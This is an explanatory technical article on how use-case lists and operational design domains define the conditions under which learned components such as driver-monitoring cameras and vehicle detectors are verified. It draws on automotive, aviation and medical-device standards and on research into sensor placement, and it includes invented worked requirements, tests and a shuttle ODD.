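# How use-case lists and operational design domains limit what safety verification of machine-learning components must cover

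## What it means to limit the conditions a learned component is verified for

A machine-learning component, such as the network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images, is a part of a larger system. It learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Before people trust their safety to such a component, engineers have to show that it works, but they cannot test it on every image it might receive. So they specify the conditions it is intended for, such as the camera and its position, the kinds of road, the weather and the speed, and verify it only for those conditions.

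Most of these conditions appear in two kinds of document. A list of use cases describes how people will use the system. An operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions the system is designed to operate in. What engineers can later claim about the component's safety depends on what these documents cover. If they cover only dry motorways in daylight, a component that passes every test may still be useless in snow.

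### A component without a full specification

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes a trained component as a function f: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y is the set of possible outputs. A true function g, usually unknown, gives the right output for each input, and the component is correct wherever f(x) = g(x).

For ordinary software, someone can often write g down as a rule, such as "open the valve above 8 bar", and a tester can check the program against it. Nobody has such a rule for a network that detects cars in camera images. Even a small greyscale image, 640 by 480 pixels with 256 shades each, has 256^307,200 possible values, a number about 740,000 digits long. Nearly all of those images are noise that no camera would record, but nobody knows how to specify, in pixel values, which ones contain a car.

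Training examples take the place of the written specification, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). That specification is always incomplete, since no one can collect every camera image paired with every possible scan from a lidar (a sensor that measures distance by laser). Engineers therefore have to assume that an input between two training examples should get an output between theirs. This assumption can fail badly, as when a system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background. More diligence would seldom supply the missing specification. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the operating domain well.

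Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification fits the real use and its hazards. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, gives the example of a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the sign was never in the specification. Verification would not catch this, because no test derived from the specification would contain the sign, but validation might. The distinction is harder to maintain when the training data serve as the specification, because a gap in the data is then a gap in the specification, and a test set that the same people gathered in the same way will probably have the same gap. For this reason, the National Academies want a separate verification and validation team to draw up its own data requirements.

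### Use cases and operational design domains

ISO defines a use case as a "description of a suite of related scenarios". A scenario is a sequence of scenes over a period of time, with the actions and events that connect them. For example, "leaving the motorway by an exit ramp" could be a use case, and a lorry cutting in fifty metres before the ramp would be one scenario within it. The description may also give the system's functional range (such as its highest allowed speed), its boundaries, and assumptions about the environment and the people operating it. It typically does not list every relevant scenario, so much of the work of specifying tests remains after the list of use cases is finished.

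The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from the car industry. It appears in J3016, the standard from the engineering association SAE International that defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. The first edition, in 2014, relied heavily on the phrase "driving mode", meaning a type of driving such as high-speed cruising or a low-speed traffic jam. The 2016 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, replaced many uses of that phrase with "operational design domain", because the conditions that matter go beyond the type of driving. A system might work only on one military base, only under 25 mph, or only in daylight. The June 2018 wording, reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system or feature is "specifically designed to function". The standard-setters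 have since developed long taxonomies of such conditions.

ISO adopted the ODD concept, clarifying that "designed" means "specified" in its standard. An ODD is therefore a description that somebody wrote, and it can be wider or narrower than the set of conditions the system can handle.

Aviation borrowed the term "operational design domain" (ODD) and defined it more strictly. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "ODD" for those of the learned component inside it. EASA defines the ODD as a set of operating parameters "together with the range and distribution" within which the component must work. The definition also includes dependencies between parameters, so the allowed range of one can shrink with the value of another. For example, a landing aid might have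 to detect the runway from five kilometres in clear air but only from one kilometre in haze. The concept paper is non-binding guidance, though EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in its notice 2025-07.

SAE's definition describes a whole driving system in terms a driver would recognise, while EASA's must extend to the inputs a network receives. Dario and colleagues observe that the boundaries at these two levels do not always match. For example, when a camera points into a low sun, the sky meets the condition "daylight", but the images may look nothing like the daylight images in the training set.

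### The conditional claim

Every safety claim that rests on such a list has the same form. Let D be the set of inputs that satisfy the listed conditions and S the required behaviour. The claim is then:

P(f(x) meets S | x lies in D) ≥ 1 − p

The claim means that if the input lies in D, the behaviour meets S with a probability of at least 1 − p. It does not cover inputs outside D, where the component may perform well or badly, and tests confined to D give no evidence either way.

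It may seem odd that probability comes into it, since a trained network that has stopped learning is deterministic and gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. The chance lies in what the world sends. Pai defines the probability of failure as a sum over all inputs,

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x),

where 1_f(x) equals 1 if the component gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs. The component's mistakes are fixed, and the traffic, the weather and the place determine how often it meets them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred on wet nights and none at any other time. In a city where wet nights supply 2% of the encounters it misses 2 in 10,000; where they supply 10%, it misses 10 in 10,000. Both cities lie inside D and the detector is the same. Hence EASA's insistence on a distribution as well as a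 range.

The tolerable p comes from the safety analysis of the surrounding system. Pai works through the example of an aircraft that uses a camera and a network to spot "No Entry" signs while taxiing and warns the crew. A missed warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are watching for the signs anyway, and aviation guidance allows minor failures at a rate of 10^-3 per flight hour. Assuming that a flight lasts four hours and meets two such signs on average, the analysis allows sign detection a failure rate of 4 × 10^-4 per flight, then halves that figure. An airport with more signs would therefore require a new calculation, even if the network stayed the same.

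For a self-driving vehicle, showing safety within the defined conditions is not enough. In its guidance, the University of York asks developers to show also that the vehicle detects when the conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a driver or by reaching a condition of minimum risk. Under the guidance, developers who cannot show enough safety within the conditions may restrict them further. This is legitimate and often right, but each restriction means that safety depends on detection and fallback for more hours of real operation.

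### Controlled and uncontrolled inputs

Engineers can control some of the conditions in D. A controlled input is one that the maker or installer can set or hold within limits, such as the camera's position, how firmly it is bolted down or the voltage it receives. Uncontrolled inputs come from the surroundings and include the light, the rain and what a cyclist does next. ISO similarly divides the causes of hazardous events into those in the system and those from outside, and it mentions that the mounting of a sensor and the optical properties of a windscreen can affect safety.

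Pai's analysis assumes a camera that works normally, is calibrated and sits on a stable mount. The safety claim relies on these assumptions of use, and whoever installs the equipment has to make them true. The claim can also depend heavily on a single controlled input, in this example the taxi speed. The aircraft taxis at no more than 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, the brakes slow the aircraft by up to 6 metres per second every second, and the network has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the network to find the sign. At 40 knots, reaction and braking alone need 97 metres, so a detector with a range of 85 metres could not raise the alarm in time, however accurate it was.

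Engineers can keep a controlled input within D with a bolt, a voltage regulator or a speed limiter, which shrinks the space they have to test. They can only observe an uncontrolled input and react to it. Human behaviour falls in between, since an instruction in a manual controls it only weakly. ISO classes switching on an automated system outside its ODD as misuse by the driver, but the standard still requires the developer to analyse such misuse where it is reasonably foreseeable. Writing "the driver will stay on the motorway" into the list therefore does not remove the need to analyse foreseeable use elsewhere.

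### Risk inside and outside the list

The total risk follows from splitting the world at the boundary of D:

P(failure) = P(in D) × P(failure | in D) + P(outside D) × P(failure | outside D)

Suppose a hypothetical system spends 99.9% of its hours inside D, where it fails 10^-6 times an hour, and 0.1% outside, where it fails 10^-2 times an hour. Time inside D contributes about 10^-6 to the overall hourly failure rate. Time outside contributes 10^-5, about ten times as much, although it averages only 3.6 seconds an hour. The overall rate is about 1.1 × 10^-5 failures an hour, or one in roughly 91,000 hours.

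The next table changes one of the invented figures at a time.

| Change | Inside term | Outside term | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-5 |
| Failure rate inside D falls a hundredfold | 1.0 × 10^-8 | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 1.0 × 10^-5 |
| Time outside D falls tenfold | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 2.0 × 10^-6 |
| Failure rate outside D falls tenfold | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 2.0 × 10^-6 |

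Cutting the failure rate inside D, which verification measures, by a factor of a hundred lowers the total by only 9%. Keeping the system inside D, or making it fail less often outside, lowers the total far more. With other figures the reverse would be true, and a warehouse robot behind a locked gate may hardly ever leave its D. Tests inside D measure neither the share of time the system spends outside nor its failure rate there, so nobody can tell from those tests alone which term is larger.

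The formula also assumes that every input falls clearly inside or outside D. In practice D is a list of parameters, and the list may omit one that matters. If it covers only light, rain and type of road, then a bright, dry street under a thick layer of fallen blossom counts as inside D. EASA calls such an input a "novelty", meaning that it fits the existing ODD parameters but would have fallen outside the ODD if some further parameter had been included. An "outlier" is an input outside the range of a parameter already on the list. The National Academies hold that any system working in an open world will meet new kinds of object even within its domain. Hours of operation with such inputs count as time inside D, and they push the true failure rate there above the rate found in testing.

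### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO wrote its standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. For example, an emergency braking system might mistake a road sign for a car ahead and brake hard on a motorway, although the camera, computer and brakes all worked as built. The standard's term for the circumstance that sets off such a mistake is "triggering condition". It classifies scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

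Scenarios fall into four areas, depending on whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Area 1 holds the known scenarios that are not hazardous, Area 2 the known hazardous ones, Area 3 the unknown hazardous ones, and Area 4 the unknown ones that are not hazardous. Listing a scenario makes it known but doesn't change the hazard, so the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2 or from Area 4 to Area 1. To move a scenario from Area 2 to Area 1, the developers have to change something. The standard's options include modifying the system, restricting its function and handing authority to the driver. Restricting the function amounts to redrawing D, and it helps only if the system stays out of the excluded conditions.

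*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, a 2026 paper, uses a simulator to show how a scenario moves from Area 3 through Area 2 to Area 1. A tool generates layouts with features such as clutter, narrow passages and blocked views, which an autonomous vehicle's navigation software has to get through. When the navigation software breaks a safety boundary, the tool flags the layout as belonging to Area 3. Safety engineers move it to Area 2 by recording it as a known hazard, and then to Area 1 by developing a mitigation.

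Such a search can shrink Area 3 but cannot show that it is empty, and the standard does not require that. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets criteria they set beforehand, and they must keep monitoring the system in the field. A list of scenarios cannot show that this risk meets the criteria, because unknown scenarios are by definition not on it. One of ISO's examples of a target is an endurance run of a stated number of hours without hazardous behaviour, which tests the system on whatever scenarios occur on the road, including any that nobody listed.

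## Listing use cases and the inputs engineers can control

A list of operating conditions usually begins as a few sentences about what somebody wants to do with the product, and turning these into something a tester can use takes work. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes five steps. The team describes the operating conditions in ordinary language, picks out the dimensions that matter (such as road type), and writes a formal version with values. It then compares an existing dataset with that version, and finally discards the recordings it does not need and collects the missing ones. One of Rabe's example values is a minimum illumination of 500 lux, roughly the light in an office. Testers can check this with a light meter, whereas they would have to decide for themselves what counts as "good visibility".

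In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) also recommend a structured, machine-readable list of parameters, which engineers can refine for each part of the system. By contrast, an entry such as "urban driving" is readable, but nobody can act on it, and a fully formal model is often impractical.

### A worked example: a driver-monitoring camera

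Rabe's steps end with a dataset, but a component team also has to say what the component must do in each condition and how to check that it does. In the following invented example, a supplier makes and sells to several car makers a camera with a neural network that estimates where a driver is looking.

1. The team states the intended use: to warn an adult driver of a passenger car who looks away from the road for more than two seconds at over 20 km/h. It also states what the camera is not for, such as detecting drunkenness.
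2. It lists the equipment variants. The camera can sit on the steering column, on top of the dashboard or in the interior mirror, and the car can have one, two or three displays.
3. It looks for anything else that could change either the image or the right answer. Light and eyewear change the image. An extra display changes the right answer, because a glance down and to the side may now mean that the driver is reading.
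4. It gives each parameter a set of values or a measurable range, and leaves no gaps between neighbouring ranges.
5. It decides what to exclude, and who will prevent or detect the excluded conditions.
6. It decides what the component must do in each range: work fully, work with reduced function, or report that it cannot work.
7. It writes a test with a pass mark for each required behaviour, before anyone has seen results.

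| Input | Listed values | Who can hold it there |
|---|---|---|
| Mounting position | Steering column; dashboard; interior mirror | Car maker, though drivers turn the mirror |
| Displays | 1; 2; 3 | Car maker, though owners add phones and tablets |
| Supply voltage | 6 to under 9 V; 9 to 16 V; over 16 to 18 V | Car maker and supplier |
| Light at the driver's face | Under 1 lux; 1 to under 50; 50 to under 5,000; 5,000 to under 50,000; 50,000 and over | Nobody |
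| Eyewear | None; clear glasses; sunglasses that pass infrared; sunglasses that block it | The driver |

The two companies control the first three inputs but not the other two, and the five inputs together make 540 combinations. The division is less clean than the table suggests, because the supplier can reduce the sun's effect even though it cannot control the sun. According to *InCaRPose* (Stillger, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), cabin cameras typically work in near-infrared light and have their own lamp, which reduces the effect of shadows and darkness.

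A camera mounted on the mirror has the opposite problem: the factory may set its direction correctly, but that direction changes when drivers adjust the mirror. Stillger and colleagues built a network that estimates how far a camera has moved by comparing its current image with a reference image. They trained it on synthetic images of car interiors and tested it on 550 real ones, all from a single car whose windscreen they had removed to make room for moving the camera. A supplier could use such a check to detect a shifted mirror, but would first have to test it in many more cabins.

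Excluding a condition is easy on paper but can greatly reduce a system's safety benefit. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Designing and Assessing Vehicle Safety Functions with a Use Case Approach* gives the example of automatic braking for pedestrians, which often failed in the dark. A car maker could honestly sell such a system as "Daytime" braking. But 76% of the 6,283 pedestrians killed on US roads in 2018 died in the dark, so the exclusion would leave out most of the deaths the system might have prevented. The article's preferred remedy is to add lidar, and both its authors worked for the lidar maker Velodyne.

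### Requirements and tests in full

Engineers should derive the required behaviour from how the component will be used. The taxiing aircraft's speed and brakes determined how soon its network had to find a sign. For the invented camera, the equivalent calculation starts with two seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 72 metres. The team might write these three requirements, again with invented numbers.

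Under Requirement 1, the component shall warn between 2.0 and 2.5 seconds after the driver's gaze moves from the road to a display, for at least 95% of such glances at each mounting position. It shall do so with the camera at any listed position and within 2 degrees of its specified direction, at 9 to 16 volts, with any listed number of displays, at any listed light level and with any eyewear except infrared-blocking sunglasses.

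In Test 1, twenty drivers sit in a test cabin and look at a display for three seconds when a cue appears on it. An independent eye tracker records when each glance starts. At each mounting position, every driver glances once in each of the 45 combinations of displays, light and permitted eyewear, which gives 900 glances. The position passes if at least 855 warnings arrive on time.

The pass mark applies to each position separately because an average could hide a bad one. For example, scores of 99%, 99% and 88% average just over 95%. The twenty drivers must also be new to the network. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) offers an example to follow. Its test images show different drivers and vehicles from those in the training images, so the network cannot score well by recognising a familiar face or seat.

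Requirement 2: When the supply voltage leaves the 9-to-16-volt band but stays between 6 and 18 volts, the component may stop estimating gaze. It shall then report "unavailable" within 100 milliseconds and resume within one second of the voltage returning to the band.

In Test 2, a programmable power supply drops from 12 to 8 volts for five seconds and returns to 12, a hundred times at the lowest rated temperature and a hundred at the highest. The tester repeats the sequence with a rise to 17 volts. The component passes if it meets both time limits every time.

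Under Requirement 3, when the driver wears infrared-blocking sunglasses, the component shall report "eyes not visible" within three seconds and shall not report "attentive" while the sunglasses stay on.

In Test 3, twenty drivers, sharing ten models of such sunglasses, each sit for one minute at each of the five light levels. The component passes if it reports "eyes not visible" on time in at least 99 of the 100 runs and never reports "attentive".

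Only the second of the three mainly tests circuits and ordinary software. The third requires no gaze estimate, but it may be the hardest to meet because the network has to detect when its input doesn't contain enough information to estimate gaze.

### When the supplier does not know the car

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, has a name for a part like this camera. A "safety element out of context" is a safety-related part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in view. The supplier assumes a use, derives safety requirements from it and verifies the part against them. It then passes its assumptions to the integrator, here the car maker, who has to establish that they hold in the real car. For the invented camera, the assumptions of use might include these:

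- The bracket keeps the camera within 2 degrees of its specified direction for the life of the car.
- The car maker stores the position and size of every display in the camera's settings.
- When the camera reports "unavailable" or "eyes not visible", the car uses another check, such as whether the driver's hands are on the wheel.

The first assumption may not stay true. In *Validating Sensors*, Razdan points out that temperature cycles, vibration and maintenance can all shift a sensor's alignment, and he recommends checking it periodically instead of calibrating the sensor only once.

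Scholz and colleagues apply the same arrangement to learned components but want more from the supplier. Besides the boundaries of the ODD, the supplier should state the input distribution it assumed and the performance it expects, and provide an interface through which the car can detect violations while running. The distribution matters, as the share of wet nights did for the pedestrian detector, because a car maker in a sunny country could satisfy every range in the table and still have far more sunglasses in its camera images than the supplier assumed.

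Suppose a van maker wants to mount the camera in a fourth position, on the windscreen pillar. ISO 26262 treats this mismatch as a change, which starts with an analysis of its impact. The engineers may conclude that the difference does not endanger the safety goal, or they may have to change the vehicle's design or the component. For a bracket or a fuse, they can often show by calculation that the safety goal is not endangered, but for a learned component they have little to calculate with. The experiments below suggest that they should expect to retest the component and probably retrain it.

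An unmet assumption is most dangerous when nobody notices it. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket flew with guidance software that its makers had verified for Ariane 4, where it had worked. The software relied on a limit to horizontal velocity that held for Ariane 4's trajectory but not for Ariane 5's. A number overflowed, both guidance units shut down, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after ignition.

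### Electrical and environmental standards

Teams can take the ranges for some controlled inputs from a standard. ISO 16750 covers environmental conditions for electrical equipment in road vehicles, including supply voltage, vibration, temperature and chemicals. Its part on electrical loads lists several supply ranges for 12-volt vehicles, such as 6 to 16 volts for equipment that must work while the engine starts and 9 to 16 volts for equipment that doesn't have to. It also specifies abnormal events, such as a jump start from a lorry's battery, which it represents as 24 volts for one minute. Another is the battery coming loose while the alternator is charging it, which can raise the voltage in a car without central protection to between 79 and 101 volts for a fraction of a second.

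The standard also defines classes for the test outcome. In class A, all functions work as designed during and after the test. In class C, a function may stop during the test but must recover by itself, and in class E someone has to repair or replace the device. Requirement 2 amounts to class A in the middle voltage band and class C in the bands above and below it, with time limits added.

In aviation, the corresponding document is DO-160 from RTCA, a US standards organisation. For equipment on a 28-volt direct-current supply, it sets a normal range of about 22 to 30 volts, with 18 volts in an emergency. The harsher category of its spike test applies 600 volts for a few microseconds. The manufacturer chooses a category for each test and records it on a form that goes to the installer. The form therefore serves as a list of assumptions of use. For example, equipment tested for a heated cabin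 should not be installed in an unheated tail.

These standards let a team treat voltage as a solved problem only if the regulator keeps voltage changes from affecting the network. Testing whether the video keeps running at 9 volts does not check the gaze estimates, which could get worse if the infrared lamp dims. In some products, the network's inputs are themselves electrical quantities. Scholz and colleagues describe a motor controller in which a network replaces a physical position sensor by estimating the rotor's angle from currents and voltages. They took the ranges for several disturbances from current-sensor data sheets, including a gain error of up to 5%, a constant offset and random noise. They required at least 95% of the estimates to fall within 3 degrees of the true angle. The network met this requirement for gain error and noise, but a constant offset within the listed range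 could make it fail. They suggest training on data with such offsets and handling the remaining errors with checks elsewhere in the system.

### Intended-use statements for medical devices

The maker of a medical device has to state its intended use, usually in a paragraph that contains much of the use-case list, and regulators assess the evidence against that statement. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its intended-use statement covers adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with the eye disease, and specifies one camera, the Topcon NW400. The agency also listed people whom clinics should not screen with the software, including those who have had laser treatment or surgery in the eye.

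Naming the camera controls that input about as firmly as a written instruction can. The patient criteria let a clinic choose whom it screens, whereas a car maker cannot choose who crosses the road in front of its cars. These controls still depend on people following the instructions. A US doctor may lawfully use a device outside its stated purpose, in which case the evidence behind the authorisation no longer applies.

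### What happens when a sensor moves

Sensor placement is the controlled input that researchers have studied most, and a small change can sharply reduce a network's accuracy. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) took detectors trained on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and tested them on three other camera rigs. One rig had five cameras, mounted only 20 to 30 centimetres higher than the original ones and with a wider view. The team gave one detector the correct positions and angles of these cameras, but its mean average precision (mAP) for vehicles was still only 0.041. This score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms.

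The team raised the detector's score to 0.420 without retraining it. Converting the images to look as if the original cameras had taken them brought the score to 0.200, and correcting for camera height added little. The rest of the gain came from correcting the timing. The new cameras recorded ten frames a second, but the detector had been trained on two, and the wrong interval made parked vehicles appear to move. The invented table above has no row for frame rate, which a careful team would add after this result.

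The damage also depends on the network's design. On a one-camera rig, the same detector scored 0.014 before any correction, while another, which uses the camera's calibration more directly, scored 0.392. A supplier that replaces the network therefore needs to retest the old mounting tolerances before keeping them.

Field of view seems to matter more than image sharpness. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study of driving models on a fixed vehicle platform, cropping the view changed the planned path 2.4 to 6.4 times as much as reducing the resolution to the same number of pixels. The study also had a setup error. The factory camera had a fixed exposure, and 97% of its frames from the local drive were more than half saturated. Software settings are controlled inputs too. Razdan notes that changing the threshold at which lidar software discards points as "ground" can shorten the distance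 at which it detects a stopped vehicle by tens of metres.

Comparisons between real vehicles mix the effect of the cameras with that of different streets and weather. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by replaying identical simulated scenes through 14 camera rigs. Three of its four detectors failed almost completely under some unfamiliar fields of view. A detector trained on a mixture of six rigs still scored 38% to 71% lower on three new rigs than detectors trained on those rigs. The detectors were weak even on the rigs they were trained on, averaging at most 0.163, and the scenes were simulated, so the ranking of effects is more trustworthy than their size. *UniDrive* (2024) found a similar ranking for one detector. Changing the lens almost disabled it, changing the cameras' height lowered its score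 by more than 10%, and changing their horizontal placement lowered it by 5.9%.

Correct calibration data can even increase a planner's error. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) tested path planners on images that software had redrawn as if the cameras had moved. When the cameras moved one metre along the car, the average error of the team's own planner's path rose from 0.49 to 6.61 metres. The error fell to 0.51 metres when the team gave one part of the network the original camera positions instead of the true ones. The network had learned from a single camera arrangement, so the correct positions for a new one were themselves an unfamiliar input.

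Lidar detectors also lose accuracy when the sensor layout changes. For *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025) recorded real data in Japan with the sensor layouts of a robotaxi and a bus. On the bus data, a detector trained on the robotaxi layout scored 53.1 out of 100, compared with 62.0 for one trained on the bus layout. Training on both and then fine-tuning for the bus gave 65.6, though some of that gain may come from having more data.

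*GBlobs* (Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2025) explains that lidar detectors usually receive the absolute coordinates of each point, and learn where objects tend to be instead of what shape they have. Moving the sensor changes those positions. The team described each small group of points by its local shape, and won a competition whose test data came from six sensor placements absent from training. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), the organisers' account of that competition, adds that a new placement changes the blind spots and the density of points, which no choice of coordinates can undo.

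The reference point for alignment also matters. *FlowCalib* (2026) compares two faults that cannot be told apart by the angle between lidar and camera alone. Detection gets much worse when the lidar is misaligned with the vehicle, but hardly changes when the camera is. An assumption of use such as "lidar and camera aligned to within half a degree" would therefore miss the more harmful fault.

*Cross-View Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Driver Monitoring System* (Bhalla, Hellert and Kasneci, 2025) describes the closest match to the invented camera. Its networks were trained to recognise what a driver is doing from infrared video, recorded by several cameras at once in the same cabin. The table gives the share of clips that one of the networks classified correctly.

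| Training positions | Right, high | Left, high | Front, high | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right only | 87.5% | 15.5% | 24.7% | 11.4% |
| Right, left and front | 87.3% | 83.4% | 78.4% | 33.9% |

Training on all three listed positions nearly solved the problem for them and barely reduced performance on the first. Results for the fourth position also improved, but the network was still wrong there two times out of three. This gives the van maker with the windscreen pillar a strong reason to treat the new position as a new variant, with its own training data and its own run of Test 1.

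### Why testing the ends of a range is not enough

Engineers often test a simple circuit at the two ends of a range. A basic voltage regulator has too little voltage to work with at the bottom of its input range and produces the most heat at the top, so the worst cases lie at the ends. If the error e(v) only rises or only falls as v goes from a to b, no error in between can exceed the larger of e(a) and e(b), so two tests cover the whole range.

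Training a network does not force its error to behave this way. The training data may cluster around a few values, such as the three mounting positions, with nothing between them. In Hashimoto and colleagues' results, the size of a camera shift was a poor predictor of the path error. For one existing planner, tilting the cameras by 5 degrees one way raised the error from 0.48 to 0.83 metres, while tilting them by 10 degrees the other way raised it only to 0.64 metres. Raising the cameras by a metre led to an error of 1.06 metres, and lowering them by 70 centimetres led to an error of 5.01 metres.

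One input can also change the effect of another. *In-vehicle alertness monitoring for older adults* (2022) reports face-detection rates for passengers at four distances from the camera, from 44.3 down to 28.2 inches. Detection improved as the camera came closer to passengers without glasses, but for those with glasses it generally improved and then dropped at the closest distance, so a team that tested only people without glasses would have chosen the wrong place for the camera.

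A limit on how fast the error can change would bound the error between tests. Suppose the error can change by at most L percentage points per degree, and two tests s degrees apart both give an error of e. Between them, the error can reach at most e + Ls/2. If L is 1 and the error is 2% at both ends of a ten-degree range, it could reach 7% in the middle. Testing every two degrees would lower that limit to 3% if every test gave 2%. Engineers can derive L for a regulator from its circuit, but finding it for a network requires a separate analysis, and the camera experiments used too few steps, too far apart, to estimate it.

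A microcontroller can also hang at an intermediate voltage even though it works at 9 volts and shuts down cleanly at zero. The reset test in ISO 16750 therefore lowers the supply voltage in steps of 5%, returning to the minimum operating voltage after each step to check that the device still works. The team with the driver-monitoring camera could similarly turn the camera through its permitted 2 degrees in each direction, in quarter-degree steps, and repeat the test with each kind of eyewear.

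## Describing the surroundings an operational design domain allows

The team with the driver-monitoring camera can turn it in quarter-degree steps, but nobody can control the rain or traffic on a public road. Engineers need agreed terms and units to list these uncontrolled inputs, because companies may disagree about how much rain counts as heavy.

### Shared lists of conditions

Khastgir (2020) drew up such a vocabulary for BSI, the British standards body, in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, known as PAS 1883. It has three branches. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions and tunnels. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and radio links. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself. Each branch is subdivided several times. Under scenery, for example, a road surface has a material,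 damage such as potholes, and temporary conditions such as ice, standing water, leaves, oil or mud. A team working through the road surface entries would have had a reason to consider the street covered in fallen blossom.

Many entries are defined by numerical ranges. Day means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux, with low light in between. Rain is light below 2.5 millimetres an hour, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100, and a cloudburst above that. Developers may choose other bands for rain, but they have to state the period and area over which they average it, because rainfall can change within seconds and over tens of metres. An average of 7 mm/h over a minute may mean 14 mm/h for thirty seconds and no rain for the other thirty. Visibility in metres describes how far human eyes can see, and Khastgir warns that it applies directly only to sensors that work at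 visible wavelengths. An infrared lidar may have a longer or shorter range than the human eye in the same fog.

An ODD that uses a general term allows all the conditions that term covers, so one that allows "rainfall" without limiting its intensity also allows cloudbursts.

This vocabulary contributed to an international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually called ISO 34503. PAS 1883 is now a guide to that standard, published as BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025). The draft of the international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the real conditions where the vehicle will work, and from the "current operational domain", the conditions at a given moment. Suppose a shuttle is designed for rain of up to 7.6 mm/h and serves a town where it rains harder several times a year. The harder rain is in the target domain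 but outside the ODD, and it is part of the current domain while it falls.

In the draft, ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain. It therefore asks for objectively measurable boundaries. It also asks, as the University of York does in its guidance, for a way to detect when the vehicle crosses them and a fallback for when it does. A limit can include time, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain.

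The six-layer model, which grew out of German research on testing automated vehicles, divides a driving scene into the road and its signs; roadside structures such as buildings; temporary changes such as roadworks; moving objects; weather and light; and digital information such as radio messages. BSI files roadworks under scenery and radio links under environmental conditions, so a company that uses both schemes has to translate between them. Testers use the six-layer model to describe one scene completely, whereas an ODD states which scenes the system is meant to handle.

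For a computer to process an operational design domain (ODD), the description must be stricter than either of these. In April 2025, ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle development, released the first version of OpenODD, a format for this purpose (ASAM, 2025). Engineers can write an ODD as a spreadsheet or in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, and convert between the two. OpenODD also works with ASAM's language for describing test scenarios, so testers can state the limits and the tests in the same terms.

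### A small ODD

The following ODD is for an invented electric shuttle between a railway station and a hospital. Its wording imitates the samples in PAS 1883.

An operational design domain can describe scenery by listing what is allowed and what is not. For example, it might allow distributor roads and minor roads, bridges and pedestrian crossings, and dry or wet road surfaces. It might exclude tunnels, rail crossings, and roads with ice, snow or flooding.

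ENVIRONMENTAL CONDITIONS
Rainfall:        we allow [0 to 7.6 mm/h, one-minute average].
Snowfall:        we do not allow [any].
Illumination:    we allow [1 lux and over].

DYNAMIC ELEMENTS
Traffic:         we allow [vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians, animals].
Shuttle speed:   we allow [0 to 40 km/h].

DEPENDENCIES
Rainfall over 2.5 mm/h:        we allow speed [0 to 25 km/h].
Illumination under 2,000 lux:  we allow only [roads with lit street lights].
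```

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy, and the ways in which parameters constrain one another the ontology. Here the last two lines are the ontology and everything above them is the taxonomy. If X is the set of all combinations within the ranges, and R₁ and R₂ are the two dependencies, then:

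D = {x in X : x satisfies R₁ and R₂}

The ranges alone allow a rectangle of 7.6 mm/h by 40 km/h on a graph of rainfall against speed. The rain rule cuts off the corner above 2.5 mm/h and 25 km/h, which is a quarter of the area. Testers who read only the ranges and spread their tests evenly would run a quarter of them on combinations the shuttle should never reach. It would be much worse if the shuttle's software used only the ranges, because the shuttle would then drive at 40 km/h in moderate rain.

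The example also does not mention fog. If unlisted conditions are allowed, the company has promised that the shuttle can cope with fog. If they are forbidden, the shuttle has to detect fog and stop. A format therefore needs a rule for unlisted conditions, and everyone who uses the ODD has to know that rule.

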